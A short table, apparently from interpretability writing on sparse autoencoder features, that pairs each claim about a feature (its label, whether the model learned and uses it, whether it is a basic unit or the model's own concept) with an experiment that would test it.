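| A label describes a feature | Test matched texts that should and should not activate it, from several sources |
| The model learned the feature | Repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights |
| The feature is a basic unit | Look for it in autoencoders of other sizes and with other training texts, and try to break it into parts |
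| The model uses the feature | Change it, and compare the effects with the prediction and with equal changes elsewhere |
| The feature is a concept of the model's own | Show both that it carries over to new texts and wordings and that changing it has the predicted effects |
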